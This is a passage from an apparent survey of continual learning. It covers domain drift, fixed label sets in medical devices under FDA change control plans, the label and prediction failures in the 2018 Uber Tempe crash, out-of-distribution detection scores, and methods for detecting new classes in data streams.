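A domain may contain no examples of a label in the fixed set. If a factory camera that detects three kinds of defect is moved to another production line, only two of them may occur there. Training on the new line then only lowers the model's score for the third defect. Lesort and colleagues' condition $\Omega_{c_2} \subseteq \Omega_{c_1}$ allows this because it rules out new labels but doesn't require all the old ones to appear. Replay can supply examples of the missing label if the memory still holds some.

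More data and better protection against forgetting can't resolve conflicting answers when the input doesn't show which one applies. Suppose the right answer for an article on holiday homes changes once the news reader buys a home, but nothing in the article shows whether that has happened. Any fixed function of the article gives the same answer before and after the purchase, so it must be wrong in one of the two periods. If the article did show the period, for example through its date, one function could be right in both.

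The remedy is to supply the context. In *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a network to classify the same faces by 40 attributes in sequence, including sex and attractiveness. They protected earlier learning by allowing only weight changes that leave the responses to earlier inputs almost unchanged. On its own, this would have made the network keep giving each face its first answer, so they added a module that rotates the face's feature vector according to a context signal. The same face then reaches the classifier as a different vector for each attribute. The network learned all 40 attributes with accuracy very close to that of 40 separate classifiers, but it needed the context signal at test time, which makes the problem task-incremental.

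Stored examples can also become outdated. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier that first learns to tell kittens from adult dogs. The data then changes to adult cats and puppies, so the boundary between the labels "cat" and "dog" has to move. When the paper's method detects such a change, it removes old examples of the affected classes from memory and stores a few new ones.

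Whether a learner should discard old examples depends on whether similar inputs will return. An old picture of a kitten is still correctly labeled "cat", even if it is less typical of current data. Discarding such pictures is a reasonable way to save memory if kittens never return. But a street-camera model that discarded its snow images every spring would have to relearn winter scenes each year.

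### Sounds and images in 2026

The 2026 edition of DCASE, a series of competitions in machine listening, included domain-incremental learning for the first time. *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Sound Classification* (Casciotti, Mulimani and colleagues, 2026) describes the task. Systems had to recognise ten sounds, such as a bark, a knock or a baby's cry, in three acoustic domains. The organisers supplied a network trained on the first domain, but none of that domain's audio. Teams then trained it on the second domain and the third in turn, without access to earlier data. They could not use outside data, and the test recordings came without domain information.

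Twenty of the 21 teams beat the organisers' baseline, which averaged 60.3% over the three domains. The winner averaged 79.6%. It was slightly worse than the baseline on the first domain, at 87.1% against 89.2%, but led by 32 points on the second and 28 on the third. The baseline had learned the new domains poorly, though it retained its old knowledge well.

The baseline has a separate set of normalisation layers for each domain. For every recording, it tries all the sets and keeps the most confident prediction. Its accuracy on the development data for the second and third domains averaged 52.5%, rising to 63.8% when the organisers told the network which layers to use. Choosing the wrong layers accounted for about a quarter of the baseline's errors, even though the task only required it to predict one of ten labels, not the domain. Casciotti and colleagues report that this choice also limited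 many of the submitted systems. The winning team froze a small expert network after each stage and combined the features of all its experts, so its system didn't have to rely on a single one.

The competition's development test set also lacked two of the ten classes for the second domain and one for the third.

For images, *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (Kong, Oh and Shin, 2026) freezes DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, and trains only a small network on its features. The method stores two average feature vectors for each class in each domain, and no images. While the network learns a new domain, the method uses these vectors to measure how far each old class has moved from a fixed reference point, and protects the classes that have moved furthest.

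They compared this method with eight others on four benchmarks and averaged the results over three runs. Forgetting here is the average drop from a domain's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

| Benchmark | Labels and domains | Accuracy | Forgetting | Best accuracy among the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORe50 | 50 objects, 11 recording sessions | 99.7% | 0.3 points | 99.6% |
| Office-Home | 65 objects, 4 visual styles | 87.8% | 0.2 points | 87.5% |
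| CDDB-Hard | Real or fake, 5 sources of images | 79.4% | 6.7 points | 81.4% |
| DomainNet | 345 objects, 6 visual styles | 61.8% | 4.0 points | 66.4% |

The CORe50 score is far above the 82.1% that UDIL achieved in 2023. The two experiments used different splits of the data, but pretrained features probably explain most of the gap, since seven of the eight competing methods also scored above 94%. With good features and mild changes between domains, forgetting under fixed labels has almost disappeared, but it remains a problem when the domains differ more. On DomainNet, which ranges from photographs to quick line drawings, forgetting rose from about 4 to 14.5 points when Kong and colleagues removed the protection for old classes. They also tuned the strength of this protection separately for each benchmark, which would be difficult in deployment when future domains are unknown.

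Like the bicycle camera, CDDB-Hard has only two labels. Every image is either "real" or "fake", but new image generators keep producing new kinds of fake. Having few labels doesn't make the changes between domains any smaller, and this method showed more forgetting on CDDB-Hard than on the other benchmarks. A competitor called DUCT lost 39 points there.

### Road scenes with different label lists

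Muralidhara and colleagues also trained their road-scene networks on three datasets: Cityscapes from Europe, Berkeley DeepDrive from the United States and the Indian Driving Dataset. Cityscapes and Berkeley DeepDrive share 19 labels. The Indian dataset has 26, including one for auto-rickshaws, which has no direct counterpart in the other two. To obtain a fixed label set, the researchers first mapped the Indian labels onto the 19 from Cityscapes.

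Combining the data helped less than it had with the weather. One network trained on all three datasets averaged 64.6%, while separate networks for each dataset averaged 68.7%. The researchers suggest this is because the domains differ too much between continents. A single function could still serve all three places, but it performed worse in each than a network trained only on that place's data.

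*MILE* keeps one shared network frozen and adds an expert module for each dataset, about 5% of the network's size. For each new image, it selects the expert whose training images had average features closest to those of the image. It averaged 66.9%, compared with 67.6% when the researchers specified the right expert. Having to select the domain lowered the score far less here than in the sound competition, presumably because street scenes from the three datasets are easier to tell apart than the acoustic domains.

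The mapping to 19 labels made this comparison possible, but it removed the auto-rickshaw as a category. Muralidhara and colleagues object that such mappings discard region-specific information and make the model less useful in that region. When they restored all 26 Indian labels, the Indian expert scored 64.9%, close to the 65.5% of a separate network. But in this test they told the system which dataset each image came from, so the problem was task-incremental. Without that information, the system would have to select the Indian expert before it could use the label "auto-rickshaw". If it selected one of the other two experts, it could not label the vehicle correctly.

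## Deployed systems that work with a fixed list of categories

Researchers who drop a class such as "auto-rickshaw" from a benchmark can restore it by retraining the model with that class included. The labels of a deployed product are harder to change, because a regulator may have authorised the product only for certain outputs, or other software may depend on them. How well concept stationarity fits such a product depends on who fixes the labels, what can change while they stay fixed, and whether every input belongs under one of them.

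### Medical devices

Beacon Biosignals' SleepStageML helps clinicians assess how well a patient sleeps. According to the device summary published by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, a neural network reads a recording of the patient's brain activity and assigns each 30-second stretch to one of five stages: wakefulness, three stages of non-REM sleep, and REM sleep. A clinician then reviews the result.

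Beacon's engineers took these labels from the manual procedure that the software automates. The list leaves few gaps because one label covers being awake and the other four divide up sleep. Some stretches are hard to label because they are noisy or contain parts of two stages, but they don't require a sixth stage. Only the sleep profession could add one, by revising its scheme.

The algorithm that assigns the labels can still change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) cleared SleepStageML in March 2024 and authorised a *predetermined change control plan* with it. According to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, SleepStageML was the first sleep device cleared with such a plan, which lets Beacon keep improving the algorithm under the original clearance. The academy's *FDA authorizes Dreem 3S algorithm updates* reports that Beacon later obtained a plan for the Dreem 3S, a headband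 that records brain activity at home.

The FDA explains these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. In the 2024 text, a plan has three parts: a description of each intended change, a protocol for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A manufacturer that departs from the plan risks seizure of the device or an injunction.

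The guidance isn't binding, but by law a change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. This is the main regulatory reason a device's outputs tend to stay fixed while its algorithm improves. The FDA illustrates which changes need a new application with a hypothetical device that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for higher sensitivity and to support more X-ray machines. The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the model to find pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The new function is as sensitive and specific as the old one, but the manufacturer still needs a new application because the plan didn't include this change and it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

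Retraining on new data and supporting new machines both fit domain-incremental learning. However, a change control plan is narrower than that scenario, because the manufacturer has to foresee the new domains. In another of the FDA's examples, software analyses photographs of skin lesions. Its plan covers additional smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, so the manufacturer can add two such phones without applying to the FDA again. Adding a thermographic camera would require a new application, even if the software's outputs stayed the same.

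A plan can also restrict what an existing output means. In a third example, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. After retraining, the model can also predict instability before it begins. The device may still produce only an alarm, but the alarm could now mean that the patient is either unstable or about to become so. The manufacturer would need a new application to advertise the prediction.

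Manufacturers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The updated device had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and to be shown non-inferior to the previous version for subgroups of patients. These comparisons are straightforward when both versions answer the same question, but if an update added a new diagnosis, there would be no earlier result for that diagnosis to compare with.

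Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it in the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this definition must be. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell a model that doesn't change after release. The proposed reform would add change control plans to Europe's device rules, but only for changes that a manufacturer can predict when it applies, so a new disease would rarely qualify.

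A fixed list of categories can cover every input and still omit a distinction that matters to the user. For example, the feeding-tube device may receive a chest X-ray that shows both a correctly placed tube and a pneumothorax. The device only checks whether the tube is misplaced, so "not misplaced" is the correct output, and its label set is complete in the same way as the bicycle camera's. But the radiologist may need to see the image urgently because of the pneumothorax, and the output gives no reason to move it up the queue.

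Lists of emotions are less likely to stay fixed than lists of sleep stages, because nobody has classified facial expressions as completely. In *Continual Facial Expression Recognition*, Churamani, Dimlioglu and colleagues (2023) argue that systems in real use have to learn new classes of expression as well as individual differences within the known ones. They therefore benchmark eleven continual-learning strategies in task-incremental and class-incremental settings. A product could keep a fixed list such as "happy", "sad" and "angry" and adapt only to new faces, which is a domain-incremental problem. It would then have no correct label for an embarrassed user, unless the list included "other".

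### When an authorised list grows

Some manufacturers add categories to a device's list. AliveCor sells a handheld heart monitor with software called KAI 12L, which interprets the recorded heart signal. In January 2026, the company announced FDA clearance for five more findings, raising the total from 34 to 39 (AliveCor, 2026). Three of the new findings describe features of the heart's rhythm, such as a short interval between two parts of the beat, and two describe the direction the electrical signal travels through the heart.

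Lengthening the list by about 15% in one update violates concept stationarity. However, the list can stay fixed between clearances, so the assumption may hold for one version of a product but not for the product's whole life. Because the change depends on the regulator's decision, engineers also know when the new label arrives and can test the complete list before release, whereas the forest monitor described earlier could encounter an unknown disease on any day.

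How a new label affects existing answers depends on how it relates to the old labels. AliveCor calls three of the new findings "rhythm modifiers", which suggests that they add detail to a rhythm the software already reports. If so, "sinus rhythm" can remain a correct answer after AliveCor adds a more specific finding.

The software for AliveCor's simpler single-channel devices is organised similarly. The device summary on Innolitics (2020) lists sinus rhythm, which is set by the heart's normal pacemaker, and several variants of it, including one with premature beats from the lower chambers. When AliveCor introduced new labels of this kind, it also promised fewer "Unclassified" readings, a label that had covered recordings the software could not otherwise classify.

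### What a residual label hides

"Unclassified" and "other" are *residual labels*, which cover everything the named labels don't, as "other disease" would for the forest monitor. A designer who includes one can keep the list unchanged for as long as the product exists.

The world inside the residual label can change a great deal in that time. Suppose a street camera has the labels "car", "bicycle" and "other", and "other" at first covers mostly prams and dogs. Delivery robots then start to use the pavement. If $k$ stands for each kind of thing under "other" and $w_k$ for its share, the distribution of images under that label is

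$$P(x \mid \text{other}) = \sum_k w_k\, P(x \mid k).$$

The robots' share of "other" rises from zero, so the distribution within that category changes, but the label set doesn't. By Lesort and colleagues' definitions, this is domain drift if the overall share of "other" stays the same. The city may see the robots as a new class, particularly if it has to decide where they may drive. Concept stationarity then holds formally because the list has no separate category for robots.

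An "other" category can make the arrival of a new class hard to notice. If a camera labels a tenth of all objects "other" both before and after robots arrive, a chart of how often it uses each label will look the same. Somebody has to examine the images, or at least their features, to find out that the contents of "other" have changed.

A residual label also often combines two different situations. An object may belong to none of the named classes, like a delivery robot, or it may belong to one that the classifier has failed to recognise, like a badly lit bicycle. A new label could help with the robot, but the bicycle needs better recognition. AliveCor's update both added labels and improved the detection of existing ones, so either change could have caused the fall in "Unclassified" readings.

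Software that acts on labels also has to handle objects labelled "other", which may not all behave alike. A program can predict that a car will follow its lane, but "other" could mean a parked trailer, a running dog or a plastic bag. Engineers have to choose a default prediction for how all of them will move. In one experimental car, the software predicted by default that an unknown object would stay where it was.

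### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system that Uber was still developing controlled the car, a Volvo SUV, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

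Uber gave the system four categories: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for unknown objects. In *Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise assume a fixed set of object labels for detectors that adapt to new conditions. Uber could revise its software between versions, and its staff regularly reviewed recorded video for this purpose.

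The woman was walking beside a bicycle, which made her a pedestrian, one of the categories on the system's list. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what the system did instead.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
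| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The labels affected the predictions partly because the software assigned goals to objects according to their labels. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still use such a person's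 observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

Second, whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the record of where that object had been. The woman's earlier positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. Without them, the software predicted that she would stay still or, once a label had lasted long enough, that she would travel along the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it still planned to steer around a stationary object. It did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

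Uber had also limited what the car could do in an emergency. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, the system suppressed braking for one second after it recognised a danger that required hard braking. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid a crash within Uber's braking limit, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

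The operator was supposed to prevent the crash, but she had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before it, and phone records showed that her phone was streaming a video. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection. The labels therefore explain why the automated system predicted the wrong path, but they only partly explain the death.

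The report explains in two ways why the system never used the label "pedestrian". Its description of the recorded data attributes this to the woman crossing where there was no crosswalk, since the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. On this account, the system's category of pedestrian was too narrow. The report's later analysis treats the missing label as a recognition error, of a kind that any developer should expect, and the lack of a jaywalking goal as a separate limitation.

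The second account fits the rest of the evidence better. The software could predict a path for a pedestrian who wasn't at a crosswalk if it kept the pedestrian label, so the label can't have been restricted to people at crosswalks. The fault lay in how the software recognized an existing class and in the rules it attached to each label. Uber also had good reason to expect the situation. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing away from intersections, and its training prepared them for jaywalkers.

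Uber's repairs support this reading. The company changed the software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk and keep an object's past positions when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay and permitted hard braking to reduce the force of a crash. The investigators' account of these repairs mentions no new category. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, the software labelled the woman as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted she would cross and began to brake more than four seconds before that time. Uber ran this simulation itself, and the software included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each repair contributed.

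The Volvo's factory-fitted safety system also worked with a short list of categories, which included vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and large animals, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, also tested a real car of the same model with a moving dummy that pushed a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

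A fifth label, "person pushing a bicycle", might have helped Uber's system if engineers had trained it on enough nighttime examples. But it would also have given the classifier one more label to switch to and from, and each switch would still have erased the record of the woman's path. Keeping that record would have helped under any of the four existing labels, including "other".

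## A new class arrives and the model is not told

Uber's test car had the label "other" for objects outside its named categories. Many classifiers have no such label, so they misclassify every object of a new class, however well they recognise the old ones.

### The forced answer

Suppose a street camera's classifier has three labels, "car", "bicycle" and "pedestrian", and delivery robots start to use the pavement. The softmax divides all the probability among the three labels, leaving none for "delivery robot" or "none of these". *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Gupta, Angioni et al., 2025) attributes such errors to the closed-set design of most models, which assumes that every input will come from a distribution seen in training.

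The wrong answer can come with high confidence. Compare invented scores for an image of a pedestrian and an image of a robot:

| Image | Car | Bicycle | Pedestrian | Probability of "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | 5 | 9 | 97.6% |
| Delivery robot | −3 | −2 | 2 | 97.6% |

For the robot, the exponentials of the scores are 0.05, 0.14 and 7.39. They add up to 7.57, and 7.39 divided by 7.57 is 0.976. Each of the robot's scores is seven points lower than the pedestrian's score for the same class, but the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and those are the same in both rows.

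The confidence can rise further. The output layer is linear, so if another robot's features were twice as large, its scores would double (ignoring the layer's constants). The doubled scores of −6, −4 and 4 would give "pedestrian" a probability of 99.96%. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that softmax confidence on unknown inputs can be arbitrarily high.

New classes also put a ceiling on accuracy. If a classifier is right about a share $a$ of inputs from known classes, and a share $\pi$ of all inputs comes from a new class, its overall accuracy is

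$$a\,(1-\pi).$$

If a model is 95% accurate on known classes and 10% of its inputs come from a new class, at most 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of its answers can be right. Even a perfect classifier for the old classes could not exceed 90%. The model will still score 95% on its original test set, because that set contains no examples of the new class.

This ceiling does not apply to the bicycle camera, because "no bicycle" is a correct label for a robot. Its network may still get robots wrong, because it was never trained on any.

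### Rejecting, noticing and counting

A system can respond to new classes in several ways, and doing one well doesn't guarantee doing the others well. The most studied response is to reject individual inputs from unknown classes. In *open-set recognition*, a classifier has to do this while still sorting inputs from known classes. This rejection is a form of out-of-distribution detection, which *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) proved is also necessary for good class-incremental learning.

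Detecting a new class requires evidence from many inputs. A single strange image could come from a robot, a badly lit pedestrian or a dirty lens, so two hundred strange images that resemble each other are better evidence of a new class.

Counting the new classes is harder still, and the right number depends partly on what the city wants to know. Delivery robots and cleaning robots may form two groups in the data, but a traffic department might want one label for both. *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) treats everything new as a single class, because its learner has no information on how to divide it.

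*OODBench* (2026) argues that nobody can verify which categories are absent from the web images and text used to train large models, so a test built from supposedly unseen categories is ill-posed. For a product with a fixed list of labels, it is still clear what counts as new. The robot is new to the camera if no label covers it, even if the underlying model has processed thousands of pictures of robots.

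### How detectors score an input

Most detectors for single inputs score how well an input fits the known classes and reject it if the score falls below a threshold. Engineers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of inputs from known classes, which requires no examples from unknown classes.

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the probability the model assigns to its predicted label. In the example above, it is 97.6% for both the pedestrian and the robot, so no threshold can separate them.

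The *energy score* retains the overall level of the scores, which the softmax discards. With the usual setting of its one parameter, the energy of an input with scores $o_j$ is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{o_j}.$$

This gives −9.02 for the pedestrian and −2.02 for the robot. A higher energy means a worse fit, so a threshold between the two would reject the robot. *VOLTA* also explains that subtracting the largest score from all of them before computing the energy gives the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability. In the example, this subtracts 9 from the pedestrian's scores and 2 from the robot's, which removes the only difference between the two sets of scores.

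A third kind of score uses the features instead of the output layer. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe the standard version, based on the Mahalanobis distance. The detector first averages the training features of each class to obtain a class mean $\mu_c$. It then pools the deviations from these means into one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features normally vary and which of them vary together. For a new input, it computes the squared distance to every class mean,

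$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c),$$

and keeps the smallest. If that distance is large, the input is far from every known class.

The covariance matrix matters because a deviation of the same size can be normal in one feature and rare in another. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that differs from the class mean by 2 in the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 in the second feature instead, the squared distance is 4/0.25 = 16.

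A variant called Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length one before these steps. Kim and Yoon add a term for the variance of the distances across classes. An input from a known class is usually close to one mean and far from the others, so its distances tend to vary more than those of an unknown input.

### How well detection works

Kim and Yoon compared these scores on networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They used two collections of "near" unknowns, which resemble the known classes, and three of "far" unknowns, which don't. The table averages their results within each group and over three network architectures. AUROC is the probability that a random known input gets a better score than a random unknown one, so guessing gives 50%. "Missed" is the share of unknown inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones.

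| Score | Near: AUROC | Near: missed | Far: AUROC | Far: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.8% | 78.4% | 84.7% | 58.4% |
| Energy | 66.8% | 82.3% | 78.1% | 62.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2% | 79.4% | 86.2% | 51.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 78.5% | 70.2% | 93.9% | 32.2% |
| MahaVar | 80.0% | 67.5% | 94.4% | 29.6% |

All five methods did worse on near unknowns, and even the best missed two thirds of them. That may not be enough to raise accuracy. Suppose again that a classifier is 95% accurate on known classes and that 10% of inputs come from a new class. If the detector rejects correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, using the best method in the table on a near unknown gives

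$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.325 \approx 0.845,$$

which is slightly below the 85.5% that the classifier achieves with no detector at all. For a far unknown, the result is about 88.3%. A detector does better than this if the known inputs it rejects are mostly ones the classifier would have got wrong. However, *VOLTA* reports that many methods that beat the maximum softmax probability at finding unknowns are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rejection can still be worthwhile without a gain in accuracy, because a person can review a rejected image, whereas a confident mistake passes unnoticed.

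The ranking of the methods also depends on the network and the data. In one comparison on near unknowns in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of 79.0%, the plain softmax score 73.5% and energy 62.4%, although energy has a better theoretical justification than softmax. In Kim and Yoon's tests, ASH-S was among the best methods on an older type of network but fell to 23% on two newer ones. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually rates unknown inputs as more familiar than known ones.

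Near unknowns can be easier to detect than far ones. For networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, *RankOOD* (2025) reports that the softmax score has an AUROC of 80.3% on near unknowns and 77.8% on far ones. The Mahalanobis distance followed the usual pattern and did worse on near unknowns (58.7%) than on far ones (69.4%).

Kim and Yoon chose the weight of their variance term using a validation set that included unknown images. A city waiting for its first delivery robot has no such images, so it would have to tune the detector on images of other objects without knowing whether robots resemble them.

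These scores measure how unfamiliar an input is, but an input can be unfamiliar without belonging to a new class. A bicycle buried in snow and a robot may both be far from every class mean. The camera should reject the robot but learn to recognise the bicycle.

### What unlabelled data leave undetermined

Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't remove this ambiguity. Imagine a clinic that knows one disease, which gives 80% of its patients a cough and the other 20% a rash. Later, half of the clinic's undiagnosed patients have a cough and half have a rash. At least three explanations fit:

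- The known disease has changed and now causes a rash in half of its patients.
- A new disease that only causes rashes accounts for 37.5% of patients.
- A new disease accounts for 50% of patients, and causes a rash in 80% of them and a cough in 20%.

Each explanation predicts the same proportions of coughs and rashes, so data from a million more undiagnosed patients would not help to choose between them. The new disease's share is not *identifiable*, meaning that different values of it produce the same observable data. To estimate it, the clinic needs either diagnoses or further assumptions.

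One assumption is that the known classes look the same as before. Zhang and colleagues express it as the *class shift condition*, in which the new data are a mixture of the old distribution and a new one:

$$P_{\text{test}} = \theta\, P_{\text{known}} + (1-\theta)\, P_{\text{new}}.$$

This rules out the explanation that the known disease has changed, but the new disease's share could still be anything from 37.5% to 100%. To fix $\theta$, the clinic must also assume that at least one symptom of the known disease never occurs in the new one. If the new disease never causes coughs, every coughing patient has the known disease. Since 80% of patients with the known disease cough and 50% of all patients do, its share is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, which leaves 37.5% for the new disease.

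Zhang and colleagues estimate $\theta$ as the largest share of the old distribution that the new data can contain, which gives the same answer. If the new disease does cause some coughs, this method underestimates the disease's share. In the third explanation, the true share is 50%, but the estimate is still 37.5%.

With several known diseases, the conditions become more demanding. Garg and colleagues prove that, on some set of symptoms that the new disease never causes, the known diseases must also have linearly independent profiles, meaning that no disease's profile is a weighted combination of the others'. They show by example that this is still not enough. Either of two stronger conditions is:

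- *Strong positivity*: within such a set, each known disease has some symptoms that no other disease causes.
- *Separability*: the new disease shares no symptoms at all with the known ones, whose profiles are linearly independent.

Under strong positivity, the calculation is simple. Suppose that 30% of patients with disease A have a symptom unique to it, and 12% of all current patients have that symptom. Then 12/30 = 40% of current patients have disease A. If a similar calculation gives 35% for disease B, the remaining 25% have the new disease.

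Garg and colleagues found that this direct approach fails when there are many classes, because the new class's share is what remains after subtracting all the others. If a method overestimates the share of each of 100 known classes by a tenth of a percentage point, it underestimates the new class's share by ten points. Their method, PULSE, first estimates how common the known classes are relative to each other and reweights the old data to match. It then estimates a single share for all the known classes together. On seven image, text and biomedical datasets, PULSE improved accuracy by 10–25% over methods that make no precise assumptions about how the data change.

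Once $\theta$ is known, an engineer can train a classifier that has an extra "new" label without a single labelled example of the new class. If $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss when the right label for $x$ is $y$, the expected loss on the new data equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\bigl[\ell(x,\text{new})\bigr] + \theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[\ell(x,y)-\ell(x,\text{new})\bigr].$$

The first term treats every unlabelled input as new. The second corrects for the known inputs among them, using the old labelled examples to replace the "new" label with the right one. Zhang and colleagues derive a version of this formula for particular losses, and *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2023) extends the approach to arbitrary losses. Because the formula subtracts one estimate from another, its value on a finite sample can fall below zero, and flexible networks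 then tend to overfit. Both papers add a correction for this.

The methods of Zhang and Garg allow known classes to become more or less common, but not to change in appearance. Domain-incremental learning deals with such changes in appearance. If these methods processed the bicycle camera's first snowy images, they could count snow-covered bicycles as part of a new class.

### Declaring a new class in a stream

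The data-stream methods that look for new classes rely on similar assumptions, though usually less explicitly. Masud and colleagues assume that members of a class are close to each other and far from members of other classes. Their method, ECSMiner, works as follows:

1. It divides the stream into chunks of equal size and trains a classifier on each chunk once the labels arrive. It keeps a fixed number of classifiers, discarding the one with the highest error on the latest labelled chunk. Each classifier also stores a boundary around its training data.
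2. When a new input lies outside the known regions, ECSMiner puts it in a buffer instead of classifying it immediately. A filter removes outliers that noise or drift may have caused.
3. For each buffered input, it compares the average distance to the nearest other buffered inputs with the average distance to the nearest members of the closest known class.
4. If enough buffered inputs are closer to each other than to any known class, it declares a new class.

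ECSMiner must classify each data point within a time limit. Masud and colleagues require this limit to end before the true label arrives, because a system that could wait for the label would not need a classifier. In credit-card fraud, for example, the label may arrive only when a customer reports a transaction.

The first heavy snowfall could make ECSMiner declare a false new class. Snow-covered bicycles may be far from every bicycle in the training data and close to each other, because their images share a white background. They would then meet both criteria for a new class. The filter helps if one of the stored classifiers was trained on images with snow. But ECSMiner keeps the classifiers that are most accurate on recent data, so it may well have discarded last winter's classifier during the summer.

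*DenDrift* (2021) describes two other methods that try to separate drift from novelty by distance. When a new cluster forms, OLINDDA measures how far its centre is from the centre of all known data, while MINAS measures the distance to the nearest known cluster. Both methods treat the cluster as drift if the distance is below a threshold, and as a new class otherwise. This works when drift changes the data less than a new class does. But snow may change an image of a bicycle more than replacing the bicycle with a scooter would, and no threshold could then classify both changes correctly.

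Cluster-based methods also miss changes that don't produce a new cluster or occupy a new region, as *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) points out. For example, a city that wanted to count electric and ordinary bicycles separately would have this problem if the two looked alike.

Komorniczak tested ECSMiner and MINAS on artificial streams that began with two known classes. These classes did not drift, and the methods received labels only for the first chunk. The results below cover streams in which five new classes appeared, at three levels of separation between classes.

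| Method | Separation | Known inputs accepted | New inputs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECSMiner | 1.0 | 73.1% | 47.3% |
| ECSMiner | 2.0 | 66.4% | 92.7% |
| ECSMiner | 3.0 | 68.6% | 99.6% |
| MINAS | 1.0 | 97.0% | 5.8% |
| MINAS | 2.0 | 96.8% | 33.2% |
| MINAS | 3.0 | 97.0% | 80.2% |

ECSMiner found nearly all the inputs from new classes when the classes were far apart, but it also flagged almost a third of the inputs from known classes. If a fifth of the inputs were new, more than half of its alarms would be false, even without drift. MINAS rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed almost all the new inputs when the classes were close together. The test put ECSMiner at a disadvantage, because it normally trains new classifiers as labels arrive.

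In a separate experiment with seven drift detectors, Komorniczak found that changes in the known classes were easier to detect than the arrival of new ones, and that a new class was easier to detect when it made up a larger share of the data. Deployed systems are likely to face both kinds of change. Mendelson and Lerner observe in *Online Cluster Drift Detection for Novelty Detection in Data Streams* that the two problems interfere with each other and need a joint solution. Proposed solutions are difficult to compare because researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate them, according to Gaudreault and Branco in *Prioritizing the Essential*.

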